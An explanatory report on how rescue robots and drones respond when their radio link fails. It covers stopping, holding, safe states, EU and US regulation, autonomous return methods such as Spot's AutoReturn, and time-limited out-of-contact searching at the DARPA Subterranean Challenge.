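A robot arm needs extra care because the operator's hand may have moved during the gap, and the arm would jump if it immediately resumed copying the hand. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes how the winning team in a contest for remotely operated humanoid robots restarted an arm after a fault. The operator saw a 3D model of the arm as a signal to wait, and the software then moved the arm gradually to match the operator's pose. This method would also suit an arm whose link has been restored.

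### Commands that arrive late

An operator whose video has frozen will probably push the joystick several times. If the network stores those commands and delivers them all at once when the link returns, the robot will carry out commands meant for a place it has already left. For example, moving forward two metres may have been safe in the corridor, but could make the robot fall if it is now at the top of the stairs.

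Each command therefore needs an expiry time. *robot command.proto*, a file that defines Spot's commands, includes status codes for a command that arrives after its end time, an end time too far in the future, and a sender that has not synchronised its clock with the robot's. The last is essential because an expiry time works only if the two clocks match.

A restored link can also leave the two ends with different records of which commands have gone through. In the forum thread *MAVLink connection freezes with heartbeat timeout and tx_buffer_overruns*, a user described an onboard drone connection that froze about 11 minutes into a flight and recovered by itself, but with the command sequence badly out of sync.

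Stop orders that arrive late need their own rule. Obeying one would do little harm to a tracked robot on a flat floor, but PX4's kill switch cuts a drone's motors at once, which makes a flying drone fall.

Another operator may have tried to take over while the link was down. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues, 2024) describes software in which a robot accepts commands from only one authorised base station at a time. The robot also refuses requests it cannot carry out, such as assisted steering when its mapping software is not ready. The authorised station can hold a lock that only it can release. This prevents conflicting orders, but it could shut everyone out if the station holding the lock loses contact. Spot's Keepalive service can mark a controller's permission as stale after a period of silence, and a rescue crew would need something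 similar.

### What the robot sends first

A robot that has been out of contact for a quarter of an hour may have a large backlog of data, and sending it all at once could overload the link it has just regained. ACHORD sorts data into three classes. It sends time-sensitive data, such as the positions of two robots about to collide, by the fastest route. Mission-critical data, such as the location of an object the robot was sent to find, must arrive, even if it takes a while. "Key" data, such as maps and routine status reports, must arrive in order but has no deadline. The software also caps how much capacity each type of mission-critical or key message can use, so that maps cannot take up the capacity needed to report a found object.

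On the first day of the Subterranean Challenge final, the team used an older scheme in which mission-critical messages also had to arrive in order. Queues grew long, and one robot's link was still congested after the robot regained contact, probably because the robots were resending messages unnecessarily. On the second day, with the new classes, the queues were much shorter. The team also ran four robots that day instead of six and left six relay nodes instead of one, so the new classes may not be the only reason for the improvement.

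Saboia and colleagues measured the whole system in a Kentucky limestone mine and on the three days of the final:

| | Mine | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring time (minutes) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Robots | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Relay nodes left | 13 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Longest gap in any robot's data (seconds) | 813 | 49 | 1,058 | 98 |
| Greatest distance from base in contact (metres) | 173 | 70 | 86 | 68 |
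| Time in contact, best-connected robot (minutes) | 16 | 14 | 20 | 47 |

The best-connected robot in the mine was in contact for only about a quarter of the hour, despite 13 relay nodes. The longest gap exceeded a minute in three of the four runs, so even the 60-second timer in the worked example would have expired. Many of these gaps happened because the robots were exploring beyond radio range, as the team intended. At one point a robot got stuck while out of contact, and another came near enough to collect its data and pass it on.

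When the link is restored, a rescue robot could sensibly send its position and condition first, then any survivor sightings, then the map, and recorded video last. The first message should also show whether the robot is moving, because people may be on their way in.

### How the operator catches up

When the video returns, it may show a room the operator has not seen before. The closest experiments on resuming control used simulated drone missions and interrupted the operators instead of cutting the radio link. Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008), in *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, had 12 people at MIT command a team of simulated drones protecting a convoy. Three times in each run, the commander had to leave for a minute to do puzzles in another room. Half of the participants came back to a timeline with icons for the events they had missed.

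Participants without military training took 13.4 seconds on average to make their first useful move, and those with it took 20.4. The timeline helped people make better decisions, especially in complex situations, but it did not make them faster, and the military participants tended to be slower with it when the decision was complex. With six people in each group, these results are only suggestive. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* describes a later study of an event timeline, in which people recovered faster and more accurately.

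Scott and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment with a replay tool. People did better when they could click on an event and see the map as it stood at that moment, particularly if they had missed a complicated change. Replaying the missed period as a speeded-up animation helped less.

Unlike these volunteers, a rescue operator knows that something has gone wrong and has stared at a frozen screen throughout. The robot may also have moved a long way. Still, a robot travelling at 0.5 metres a second would cover 7 to 10 metres in the time the volunteers needed to get going again. Once the link returns, the robot should stay still until the operator has looked at a short list of events, such as when contact failed, where the robot went and what it found, and has asked for control.

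## Choosing the first response: stop, hold, sit or land

When a robot's heartbeat timer runs out, the robot needs an immediate response before it tries to return home or continue searching. For most machines, that response is to stop. The practice comes from factories, where presses, conveyors and robot arms injure people by moving, so cutting the power usually removes the danger. Stopping needs no map, camera or judgement, so little can go wrong. In a factory, a technician can then walk up to the machine, find the fault and restart it, and the owner loses only some production.

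The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, requires that stop controls take priority over start controls and that a machine cut the energy supply to the parts concerned after a normal stop.

Much of this reasoning fails at a disaster site. Some robots need power to stay upright or in the air. A robot may stop where it is in danger or in somebody's way, and often nobody can walk up to it, as TEPCO found with Quince. The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and its rules deal with harm that the machine itself might do. They don't cover harm to a survivor whom a halted robot never reaches, so the crew has to weigh that separately.

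### The safe state of each kind of robot

A tracked or wheeled robot on level ground has the simplest safe state, because it can stand indefinitely with its motors off and its brakes on. On a slope or staircase, it needs enough grip and brakes that hold without power. Relying on either would be risky on the dusty ramp that nearly trapped the PackBots at Fukushima.

A four-legged robot stays up by constantly adjusting its motors, so cutting the power makes it collapse. On a flat floor it should stop, lower its body to the ground, and then switch off its motors. A staircase may not have room for this. In that case the robot has to either keep standing, which drains the battery, or walk to the nearest landing without an operator watching.

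Two-legged robots are even harder to stop safely. In an ordinary walking step, the body is already falling towards where the next foot will land, so a robot that locks its joints at that moment will topple over. The quickest way for it to stop safely is to finish the step, put both feet down and bend its knees. A humanoid that walks slowly enough to keep its weight over the standing foot can stop at any point in the step. The WPI-CMU team's humanoid in the DARPA Robotics Challenge could freeze automatically. Even with both feet down, most humanoids need power to keep their balance.

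A drone can hover or land. Hovering uses roughly as much power as flying, so it only delays the landing, and the drone will drift if it doesn't know its position. Landing saves the battery but puts the drone on whatever lies below, which may be water, rubble or a person. Losing both the link and position is worse than losing either one. The Skydio 2 and 2+, made by the American company Skydio, use their cameras and GPS to come straight down in an emergency. If neither the cameras nor GPS work, the drone descends quickly using only its barometer and may drift sideways.

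When an arm is holding a load, the usual danger is that it will drop it. The Machinery Regulation requires that no moving part of the machine, and no piece it is holding, fall or be thrown out when a communication link fails. The gripper and joints therefore need to hold without power or new commands. But an arm that was pushing against something should ease off, because locked joints could keep a person pinned against a wall. A heavy load on an outstretched arm can also tip over a small vehicle that stops on a slope.

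In several of these cases the robot has to move in order to stop safely. The regulation's emergency stop rules allow for this. An emergency stop device must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and must trigger protective movements where necessary. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk.

### When stopping does harm

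Where a corridor or staircase is wide enough, the operator can drive the robot along one wall so that an unplanned stop leaves room to get past. If the robot keeps a map of its route, the crew can also set it to back up to the last wide place and halt there.

Radiation matters little to the choice unless it is very strong. At the 40 millisieverts an hour that TEPCO measured on the floor where Quince stopped, the robot would have taken more than four months to receive the dose that disabled a laser scanner in its developers' tests, and its battery would have died long before. At 100 sieverts an hour, the same scanner would fail in about an hour and a quarter. A rule to stop and wait for rescue is therefore reasonable at the lower dose rate but close to abandoning the robot at the higher one.

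Rising water also limits how long a robot can wait. If the water rises 10 centimetres an hour from floor level, it will reach electronics mounted 20 centimetres above the floor in two hours. A robot in a mine may stop in a dip, where water collects first, and the operator may not have noticed the dip on the way in.

Batteries set a shorter limit for drones. Suppose a drone can fly for 25 minutes and loses contact after flying straight out from its launch point for ten. It needs ten minutes to get back, and the crew wants two minutes in reserve for landing, which leaves three minutes for hovering. If the drone hovers for five minutes, it will use up its reserve, and if it hovers for longer, it will come down somewhere along the route.

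Landing at once is the most dangerous choice for a drone above people. It should hover until it can move to a landing place that the crew has already checked, and land where it is only when its battery is too low to do anything else. The crew must choose that place before take-off.

A crew can use these limits to set a maximum holding time by working out which harm would come first. After that time, the robot needs another instruction, such as retracing its route, as Boston Dynamics' Spot does with the AutoReturn function.

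### What two drone makers set by default

The first response varies a good deal between products. Skydio's drones normally wait and then return. Hovermap, a laser-scanning unit from the company Emesent that maps its surroundings and can fly the drone carrying it, finishes its assigned route first. These are the documented steps:

| Drone and situation | First response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Skydio 2/2+, not following anyone | Hovers for a waiting time that the user sets | Climbs, then flies to the chosen home point |
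| Skydio 2/2+, following a person | Keeps following for 20 seconds, then hovers for the rest of the waiting time | Climbs, then flies to the chosen home point |
| Skydio 2/2+, return switched off | Hovers until the battery is low | Lands |
| Hovermap, flying a planned route, loses its tablet app | Continues to the last waypoint | Returns home |
| Hovermap, pilot steering with assistance, loses the remote control | Starts returning home | Continues home |

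Skydio gives an example of the second case. If the user has set a 30-second wait, the drone follows its subject for 20 seconds, hovers for ten and then flies back. It can stop following sooner if its battery is low. Once the drone is back, an optional setting makes it hover before landing, for 240 seconds by default and 300 at most.

The rule for tracking makes sense for filming, because a fast-moving subject often passes behind something that briefly blocks the signal, but it needs more thought in an emergency. A firefighter jogging at three metres a second would draw the drone another 60 metres into the site in 20 seconds. If the user has not set a home point, the drone flies back to the last place where it was tracking someone while connected, which could be directly above the crew.

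The drone also climbs before it returns, by default to 32 feet (9.7 metres). The user can set that height relative to the launch point or the drone's current position. The climb clears most obstacles outdoors. Indoors there is usually a ceiling in the way, so a route that begins with a climb is wrong for a collapsed building, even though the drone's obstacle avoidance stays on.

Hovermap gives the robot more discretion. If a drone loses contact at the second of ten waypoints spaced 20 metres apart, it will fly another 160 metres before it turns for home. This suits a drone built to map places that radio does not reach, and a person has chosen every waypoint. But the crew cannot change the remaining eight while the drone is out of contact.

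If a Hovermap drone regains contact while returning, it continues to its home point or an alternative rally point unless the operator cancels the return. This avoids the turning back and forth that a weak link can cause.

Hovermap handles one failure at a time, in order of priority. A critically low battery ranks above a lost link, so a drone on its way home will land wherever it is if its battery becomes critically low. A low battery also ranks above a lost link and sends the drone home even if it hasn't finished its waypoints. The crew should check whether the low-battery threshold accounts for the distance back, because a fixed percentage that is enough near the entrance may be too little at the far end of a tunnel.

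If heavy dust stops a Hovermap drone from planning a path, it retraces its route for up to 30 metres. During that time it cannot detect obstacles that have moved into its way, such as a rescuer who has followed it down a corridor.

Some of these responses also depend on a person still being in contact. When Hovermap loses its main source of navigation, it waits up to ten seconds for a replacement. It flies home if it finds one and lands if it does not. Emesent's instructions tell the operator to take control in the meantime, which is impossible if the link is also lost. Similarly, with Skydio's "Always Ask" low-battery option, the drone waits for the user to order a return, which an operator without a link cannot do. The drone would presumably hover until its two-minute warning ran out and then make a forced landing.

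A manual describes what the maker has set a product to do, but is not evidence that the product does it in smoke, dust or a steel-framed stairwell. Skydio's guide to lost connections on the Enterprise version gives the tracking time as 20 seconds, while its guide to emergency behaviour gives 30. The difference is small, but a crew that needs to know when the drone will leave has to time it on its own machine, with its own settings.

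### What the law requires of ground robots

The Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled machinery, such as a remotely steered robot, to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control or if the machine detects no validation signal (in effect a heartbeat) within a specified time, which the maker chooses. For all wireless control, the regulation also requires that a failed or faulty connection not lead to a hazardous situation. The same applies when a connection is restored.

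The regulation has no special rules for legged robots. Its section on stopping requires the power to be cut after a stop, but that section does not apply to a machine's travelling function. This seems to allow a four-legged robot to stay standing under power, or to sit down before the power is cut. Where current technology cannot fully meet a requirement, the maker must come as close to it as possible, which may matter for humanoids.

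Robots that drive themselves fall under different provisions. The regulation calls a machine "autonomous mobile machinery" if it can ensure its own essential safety functions as it travels and works, without constant attention from an operator. Such a machine must stay in an enclosed, protected zone or detect people, animals and other obstacles near it, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. A disaster site has no protected zone, so a robot that travels alone there needs to detect people.

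Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function that gives a person information and lets them stop it, start it or send it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. A strict reading would rule out searching or even driving home beyond radio range. But the regulation defines the supervisory function as surveillance that is not permanent, which suggests that some gaps are acceptable, and it sets no limit on their length. A maker who wants to sell a robot that explores out of contact should settle this question with the authorities early on.

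These rules will apply from 20 January 2027, when they replace the 2006 Machinery Directive. Dealers can still sell machines that were lawfully on the market before then. The European Union amended the regulation in July 2026 as part of its changes to the AI Act, but did not change the starting date or the wording on wireless control and stopping. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI systems that are safety components in machinery, or are themselves machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. A robot that travels home alone through a building full of rescuers would need a similar system.

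Industrial standards take the same approach to a lost signal. IEC (2017), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for wireless machine controls, describes "neutral frames", messages that contain no dangerous command but keep the signal valid so the machine does not stop automatically. Neutral frames also prevent dangerous movements when contact is first made or restored. The 2025 edition of the main safety standard for industrial robots refers to IEC (2017).

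A draft second edition, IEC (2025), adds cybersecurity requirements, including protection against jamming. This matters because anyone with a jammer can halt a robot that stops whenever it loses its signal. National committees finished voting on the draft in February 2026, and publication is planned for June 2027.

### Exemptions for emergency services

The Machinery Regulation has no general exemption for fire and rescue services. It excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, such as robots built for police bomb squads, but covers robots built for firefighters. It excludes machines for nuclear sites only where complying might undermine the safety of the installation. Research machines are exempt if they are for temporary use in laboratories, so a prototype that its developers take to a collapsed building would not be exempt. A rescue organisation that builds a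 robot for its own use counts as the manufacturer.

The regulation has an emergency procedure that lets a member state authorise certain machines before an outside body has carried out the usual assessment. It applies when the EU has declared an emergency in its internal market and listed the machines as crisis-relevant. The maker must still show that the machines meet the safety requirements, including those on lost communication.

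These rules govern how makers design and sell robots. They do not cover which of a robot's settings a fire crew should use during a response, although member states may make their own rules to protect workers and others while machines are in use.

### The rules for drones

Drones, apart from any machinery mounted on them, fall under aviation law instead. In the United States, Part 107, the existing rule for small drones, requires the pilot to ensure that the aircraft poses no undue hazard to other people, aircraft or property if control is lost for any reason, but it does not prescribe hovering, returning or landing. It also normally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight, which a pilot cannot do once the drone has flown into a building.

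Part 108, a separate rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed on 7 August 2025, would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Badgi (2026) expects the rule to transform emergency response, among other uses. The FAA had 16 months from the proposal to issue the final version. On 3 December, four days before the deadline, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that this version had been under government review since 10 July. Its wording may differ from the proposal, so American crews cannot yet base a lost-link policy on it.

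The European Union's product rules for common classes of small drone require a drone that loses its data link to either recover the link predictably or end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people. Emergency services have more freedom in the air than on the ground. EU aviation law does not cover search-and-rescue or firefighting flights that public authorities carry out or commission, unless a member state chooses to apply it, so national rules govern those flights. In the United States, public agencies can fly under their own FAA authorisations and ask for rapid approval to exceed the normal limits during an emergency.

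## Letting the robot travel back to regain contact

A robot that has stopped and waited without regaining contact can try going back to where the link last worked, which may be close. Achey, Crockett and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Modulated Adaptive Communication Improves Multi-Agent Robotic Exploration*, measured the signal between two robots in a narrow corridor. It stayed strong for 40 metres, then fell quickly and cut out after one robot turned into a side hallway. Moving back round the corner would probably have restored it.

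To return, the robot needs information it stored on the way in, a rule for choosing where to go, and a rule for when to stop.

### Retracing the recorded path

The simplest method is for the robot to retrace its route. It records its position at regular intervals on the way in. When it loses contact, it goes back through the recorded points, latest first, until the signal returns or it reaches the start.

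Hada, Mori and colleagues (2010), in *Communication recovery using autonomous backtrack function for remote control mobile robot*, built such a system for a real rescue robot. One program monitored signal strength, another recorded the path, and a third switched the robot from remote control to backtracking. In an office building, the robot lost its wireless connection and drove back along its path until its operator regained control. An office is easier to drive through than a wrecked building, but the test shows that the method needs little autonomy.

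A robot can also plan its own way back. Alishev, Lavrenov and colleagues (2018), in *Network failure detection and autonomous return algorithms for a crawler mobile robot*, mounted a laser scanner on the Servosila Engineer, a Russian tracked robot. The robot built a map and tracked its position while a person drove it. After a period without control messages (five seconds in their example), it used the map to plan a route back to its starting point and drove there. The manufacturer's software cut the motors after one second without a message, so the robot would presumably stand still for about four seconds before setting off.

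Alishev and colleagues tested a real robot in a university building and spent much of their effort on tuning. With untuned settings, one mapping program produced a faulty map of a doorway. In early driving tests, the robot was inaccurate and sometimes started a recovery routine by accident. It also sometimes rocked back and forth at its destination because nobody had set how close it needed to get. The team does not report how many returns succeeded.

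A planned return route can be shorter than the outward one and avoid new obstacles. But the robot's scanner was mounted level on top, so it detected walls and desk legs at only one height and would have missed a hole in the floor. On a damaged floor, a robot like this should retrace its outward route, leaving it only where something blocks the way.

The Servosila robot cancels its return as soon as a control message gets through, which can be too early on a weak link. It should keep returning until the link passes a stricter test, such as the eight-in-ten rule for heartbeats.

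A robot can also turn back too early. At a Tokyo Fire Department training ground in 2010, Hada and Takizawa found that a robot using ordinary Wi-Fi equipment could stand still for several tens of seconds while its radio switched from one access point to the next. A rule to turn back after five seconds without contact would have sent the robot away just as it was coming into range of the next access point. With their own relay equipment, the switch took little more than half a second.

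### AutoReturn on Boston Dynamics' Spot

By default, Spot sits down and powers off when it loses contact with its operator. Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* describes an optional function that makes the robot walk back along its recent path instead. The main setting, maximum displacement, limits Spot's straight-line distance from the point where the return began, but not the total distance it walks.

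The limit is the straight-line distance from where Spot lost contact, so the robot may walk much farther than the limit. If the crew sets it at 11 metres, Spot walks back at most 11 metres along a straight corridor and stops. But if its route was a hairpin that ran ten metres along one corridor, three metres across and ten metres back along a parallel corridor, no point on the route is more than about 10.4 metres from where Spot lost contact. It may therefore walk all 23 metres and finish three metres from where it began. Anyone who took the limit to mean walking distance could meet the robot where they did not expect it.

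If the path back leads outside the permitted circle, Spot stops at or before the edge, even if it would have regained the signal a metre further on. If it still has no contact when the return ends, it follows its normal response to a lost link and sits down and powers off where it stopped.

Spot's emergency stop has its own timer, which AutoReturn does not override. When the link fails, the operator's computer can no longer respond to the emergency-stop check, so Spot sits down and powers off when the timer expires, even if it is halfway through a return. At 0.5 metres a second, Spot could walk at most 15 metres before a 30-second timeout.

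Boston Dynamics warns that AutoReturn can make the robot travel unexpected distances by itself, which can endanger people nearby. It advises users to keep the displacement limit and the emergency-stop timeout as low as possible. But if they are too low, the robot will stop before it reaches the signal. A crew should therefore base both on the distance back to the last point of reliable contact, and update them as the robot goes deeper. AutoReturn works only for the operator who switched it on, so a colleague who takes over has to switch it on again.

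### Going to a place with a good signal

If the robot records signal strength along with its position, it can head for a particular place instead of retracing its path point by point. Achey and colleagues designed a method of this kind for a flying scout that has to send data to a slower ground robot behind it. For every recorded point where the signal was strong enough, the scout adds up the time it would take to get there, send the data and return to where it stopped exploring. It then picks the point with the lowest total.

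The sending time comes from Shannon's formula for the most data a radio channel can carry:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

Suppose the scout has to send 100 megabytes over a channel 20 megahertz wide. Where signal and noise are equally strong, the channel can carry at most 20 megabits a second, and the transfer takes 40 seconds. Where the signal is ten times stronger than the noise, it takes about 12 seconds. If the scout flies at one metre a second and has to return afterwards, going to the better spot saves time only if it is less than 14 metres further back. Real radios fall short of Shannon's limit, so actual transfer times would be longer.

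Achey and colleagues ran 480 simulations in three cave-like layouts. With this method, the scout's path was up to 58% shorter than when it flew back to within a metre of the ground robot each time. Most of the saving came from not flying all the way back. In a long tunnel with 100 megabytes to send, the scout travelled 48.0 metres with the full calculation, 48.2 metres when it sent from the first place with a usable signal, and 98.4 metres when it made the complete return. Requiring a strong signal for a transfer this large raised the distance to 96.8 metres. An operator who needs live video to steer may have to accept a similarly long return.

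A recorded spot can also lose its signal. In *RCAMP*, Caccamo, Parasuraman and colleagues (2017) report that when they helped Italian firefighters survey historic buildings after the Amatrice earthquake, the access points had to be moved regularly so that the robot could reconnect. If the access point serving a recorded spot had moved, a robot returning there might find no signal and would need a second instruction, such as retracing its path to the start.

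### Open space, higher ground or a teammate

In *When Good Comms Go Bad* (2004), Ulam and Arkin compared four responses to lost contact within a team of robots. A robot could retrace its path, move into nearby open space, climb a nearby slope or head for the last known position of its nearest teammate. They sent teams across two simulated military training towns, with 20 missions in each. Every robot started on the west side and had its own goal on the east side. In the control runs, the robots did not try to restore contact.

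These are the results for teams of two, with both robots using the same response:

| Response to lost contact | Robots that reached their goal | Time to restore contact (simulation steps) | Area covered (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 95% | 140 | 1,491 |
| Retrace the path | 34% | 80 | 1,193 |
| Go to the nearest teammate | 98% | 69 | 1,452 |
| Go to open space | 25% | 362 | 4,186 |
| Go to higher ground | 46% | 474 | 1,220 |

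Having robots retrace their routes restored contact quickly but caused most missions to fail. In many cases, robots had lost contact because two of them passed on opposite sides of an obstacle. After retracing, a robot regained the signal, resumed its old route and lost contact again at the same obstacle. When all the robots in a team of four retraced at every break in the network, none reached their goals. Heading for a teammate worked better because it put both robots on the same side of the obstacle.

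The control runs went better than they would have in a rescue. Ulam and Arkin's robots were crossing town in the same direction, so they could come back into range by carrying on. That would rarely help a robot going deeper into a building, because it is moving away from its operator. Repeated losses of contact may also matter less when a person is driving the robot, because that person can choose another route after regaining control. A robot that drives itself needs to mark the place where it lost contact and avoid it.

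Robots that moved into open space covered almost three times as much ground as the control team but took more than twice as long to reconnect. In a damaged building, this response would send the robot into unexplored rooms with nobody watching, which is more like searching than returning. Going to higher ground was the slowest response. It is useless where there is no slope, and indoors the nearest slope may be a pile of rubble.

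Ulam and Arkin also used two real robots to test every response except climbing, mainly on university playing fields. The robots navigated by satellite, and the signal losses came from a simulation or from data collected at one of the real training towns. Early results matched the simulations.

The researchers then let each robot choose a response that suited its surroundings and switch to another if it had not regained contact within a set time. In teams of four where only the cut-off robot reacted, this produced a higher completion rate than the control or any fixed combination. A rescue robot could use a time limit in the same way, to decide when to switch from one method of return to the next.

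All four responses depend on particular places, but new obstacles may cut those places off, as Marchukov and Montano (2025) point out in *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes*. They simulated seven robots in a space 100 metres square, where doors opened and closed and obstacles appeared at random. The robots had to form a chain of radio links from a base to a goal. The chain took an average of 50 seconds to form when every group of robots predicted where the others would go and set off to reconnect, compared with 112 seconds when one group went looking while the others waited.

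But in four other layouts, robots that were trying to find each other kept swapping places without meeting. A crew that sends a second robot after a stranded one can avoid this by having the stranded robot stay where it is. *Connectivity Maintenance and Recovery for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2025) instead presents a planner that moves ten disconnected robots closer together until they reconnect, even if that takes them away from their goals.

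### Planning with a map of signal strength

Caccamo and colleagues' RCAMP planner estimates the signal in places the robot has not visited. The robot measures signal strength as it drives. After about five metres, a statistical method called Gaussian process regression begins to estimate the strength elsewhere and how uncertain each estimate is. A laser scanner supplies a three-dimensional map, and the software rates how hard each point on it is to cross. The planner scores each step of a possible route as follows:

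step cost = (step length + estimated distance left) × terrain penalty × signal penalty

signal penalty = 1 + weight × confidence × time factor × (best signal − predicted signal) ÷ (best signal − worst signal)

The terrain penalty has a similar form. With a weight of one and full confidence, a step to the point with the worst signal counts as twice as long as an equal step to the point with the best signal. The time factor starts at one and shrinks as the planner searches, so if a route is hard to find, the signal gradually stops affecting the choice of route.

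After losing contact completely, the robot heads for the access point if it knows where that is, and otherwise for its starting point. This limits the search. The route favours places with a strong predicted signal, so the robot should reconnect before it arrives.

Caccamo and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation, in three scenes:

- The shortest route to the goal left Wi-Fi coverage. An ordinary planner took it and lost contact, while RCAMP went round through the covered area.
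- An access point failed during the trip. The robot connected to another one, relearned the signal map and changed its route to stay in range.
- An operator drove the robot out of range. It returned until it had a connection, then carried on to its goal.

They repeated the scenes several times but report example runs rather than success rates, and they left tests on real robots for later. Their statistical model assumes that signal strength varies smoothly from place to place. That assumption suits open ground better than the corridor that Achey and colleagues measured, where the signal dropped sharply at a corner.

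### What can defeat a return

Small errors in a robot's estimate of its position add up as it moves. If the error grows by 1% of the distance travelled, a robot that goes 100 metres past a doorway and back will be about two metres off when it reaches the door again, and may steer into the wall beside it. Satellite navigation would correct the error, but it seldom works inside buildings. The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (2025), a manual of drone tests, notes that drones typically use GPS to return home and that only some can return without it.

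A robot can avoid most of this problem by steering relative to its recorded path. *Lunar Rover Cargo Transport* (2026) describes a method called teach and repeat, in which the robot stores sensor readings along the route and compares them with new readings when it drives the route again. It can then follow the path accurately even if its position estimate drifted during recording. The camera version depends on the lighting, so it could fail in smoke or during a power cut. A robot that turns round also sees the route from the opposite direction, so one with only a forward camera may do better to reverse out.

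The path back may have collapsed or flooded. *Robust Visual Teach-and-Repeat Navigation with Flexible Topo-metric Graph Map Representation* (2025) describes an office test in which an older path-following method stopped in front of an obstacle, while the paper's new method went around it and rejoined the path. Boston Dynamics warns that a trapped Spot may keep trying to return until its battery runs low, and that a blocked path may leave it in a worse place than before. Marchukov and Montano's simulated robots followed the walls of a blocked room to look for another exit, which could use a lot of battery in a large hall. A crew should therefore limit how long the robot tries to get past an obstacle.

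Flooding can be harder to detect, because a laser or camera may not show how deep the water is. A dip the robot drove through safely on the way in may hold too much water to cross an hour later.

A robot may be able to drive down a dusty ramp, which takes little grip, but not climb back up, as nearly happened to the PackBot at Fukushima. RCAMP would not detect this, because it rates the difficulty of each point on the map regardless of which way the robot is going. While the link still works, an operator can check by stopping the robot just after it starts down and backing it up a metre. If the tracks slip, the crew should either not send the robot down or accept that it may not return.

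A robot with a trailing cable has to retrace its path exactly, winding the cable in as it goes, because a shortcut may loop the cable round a pillar. If the cable has already snapped, as Quince's did, the winder may have nothing to pull against, and the loose end could catch in the tracks. Being able to drop the cable would help, but the robot would then need a way to return without it.

People may also have entered behind the robot. A rescue team might be on the stairs, or have closed a fire door, laid a hose or put up props across the route. None of this will be on the robot's map, so if it relies only on its recorded path, it could drive into a person. The crew should lower the distance limit or switch off the automatic return before anyone follows the robot in, because they can't do either once the link has failed. If they have to leave the return on, the robot can sound a warning before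 it moves and stop when its sensors detect anything new in its path.

### Turning back while the link still works

A robot that turns back before it loses contact avoids many of these problems, because a person can still watch it and stop it. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT, 2025) has developed software that uses a robot's cameras and laser scanners to predict signal strength a few seconds ahead. In mock-up environments, its predictions were accurate to within 3 decibels, which is a factor of two in power. The test sites included a replica of the stairs in Fukushima Daiichi unit 1, and the institute also used the predictions to control a robot. With three seconds' notice, a robot moving at 0.5 metres a second has 1.5 metres in which to stop.

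Researchers have also planned whole routes to avoid areas with weak signal. Hada (2019), in *A study on path planning based on estimated communication condition*, simulated how radio waves spread through a building, and used the results to plan such routes and to decide where to put relay nodes. Liu, Ohsita and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity*, studied robots that get their next instruction from an AI model on a remote server. Their planner chooses where the robot should send each request from, so that the answer arrives before the robot runs out of instructions. In a simulated building with a signal map based on real measurements, it completed more tasks than the methods they compared it with.

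A backup radio can also let a person bring the robot back. *移動ロボット遠隔退避時における操作性低下の軽減を目的とした操作プロトコルの提案* (Takagi, Sawai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to steer a robot with a gamepad after its main wireless link fails, using LoRaWAN, a long-range radio system whose data rate is too low for live video. Delays also make steering harder. But a few bytes are enough to tell the robot to stay where it is, for example because there are people on the stairs.

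## Letting the robot search out of contact for a set time

A robot that turns back whenever it loses the signal will never search rooms beyond radio range, where people may be trapped. A crew can instead let it keep searching without contact for a set time.

Most of the public evidence on this option comes from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, probably the largest trial so far of robots working out of contact.

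### How the challenge worked

The challenge ran for three years, cost $82 million and drew more than 300 competitors in 20 teams. DARPA held one round in a coal mine in 2019 and another in a nuclear plant in 2020, then cancelled a planned cave round. The final, in September 2021, combined all three kinds of site in one course at the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky. Eight teams competed in it with physical robots.

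In the deciding run, each team had 60 minutes to find up to 40 objects, including fire extinguishers, gas-filled rooms and mannequins that stood in for survivors. Only one person, the supervisor, could command the robots. DARPA allowed each team 45 reports, and a report earned a point if it named the right type of object and placed it within five metres of its true position. A find counted only once it had reached the base station and the supervisor had submitted it, so a robot that lost contact earned nothing for what it found afterwards unless it regained contact.

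DARPA also made it hard for robots to return. One hidden mechanism closed an opening after a robot went through, and another dropped an object from the ceiling as a robot passed. Motion sensors set off smoke machines. But the teams had to stay outside and the survivors were dummies, so the contest did not test how safely an unsupervised robot moves among people.

### How the winner's robots decided when to come back

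Team CERBERUS won with four-legged ANYmal robots that had to stay in contact unless the supervisor had allowed otherwise. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, a program on each robot repeatedly worked through a series of checks, including these:

1. If the robot has not moved for a set time, it retraces its path.
2. If the supervisor has sent a command, that command takes priority over the robot's own plans.
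3. If the supervisor has granted a time budget and it has run out, the robot plans a route home.
4. If the supervisor has not granted a budget, the robot pings the base station, which means sending it a short message that calls for an answer. After a set number of failed pings in a row, the robot retraces its path until it reconnects.

The fourth check applied only to robots without a time budget, so a robot with time left kept searching when the link failed. The supervisor granted each budget for a particular task, while the robot was still in contact, and could not extend or cancel it afterwards. The route planner also sent a robot home if it lacked the endurance to explore one step further and still return.

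In the deciding run, search budgets ranged from 5 to 13 minutes. They didn't include the journey back, which could take as long again, so a robot with a 13-minute budget could be away for 26 minutes, almost half the run, or longer if something blocked its way. Anyone waiting to follow the robot in needs to know the total time it could be away.

When a robot reconnected, it sent its map and stored finds to the base. The supervisor checked the finds and gave the robot another task. The team believed that short, frequent trips worked better than long ones that ended near the close of the run.

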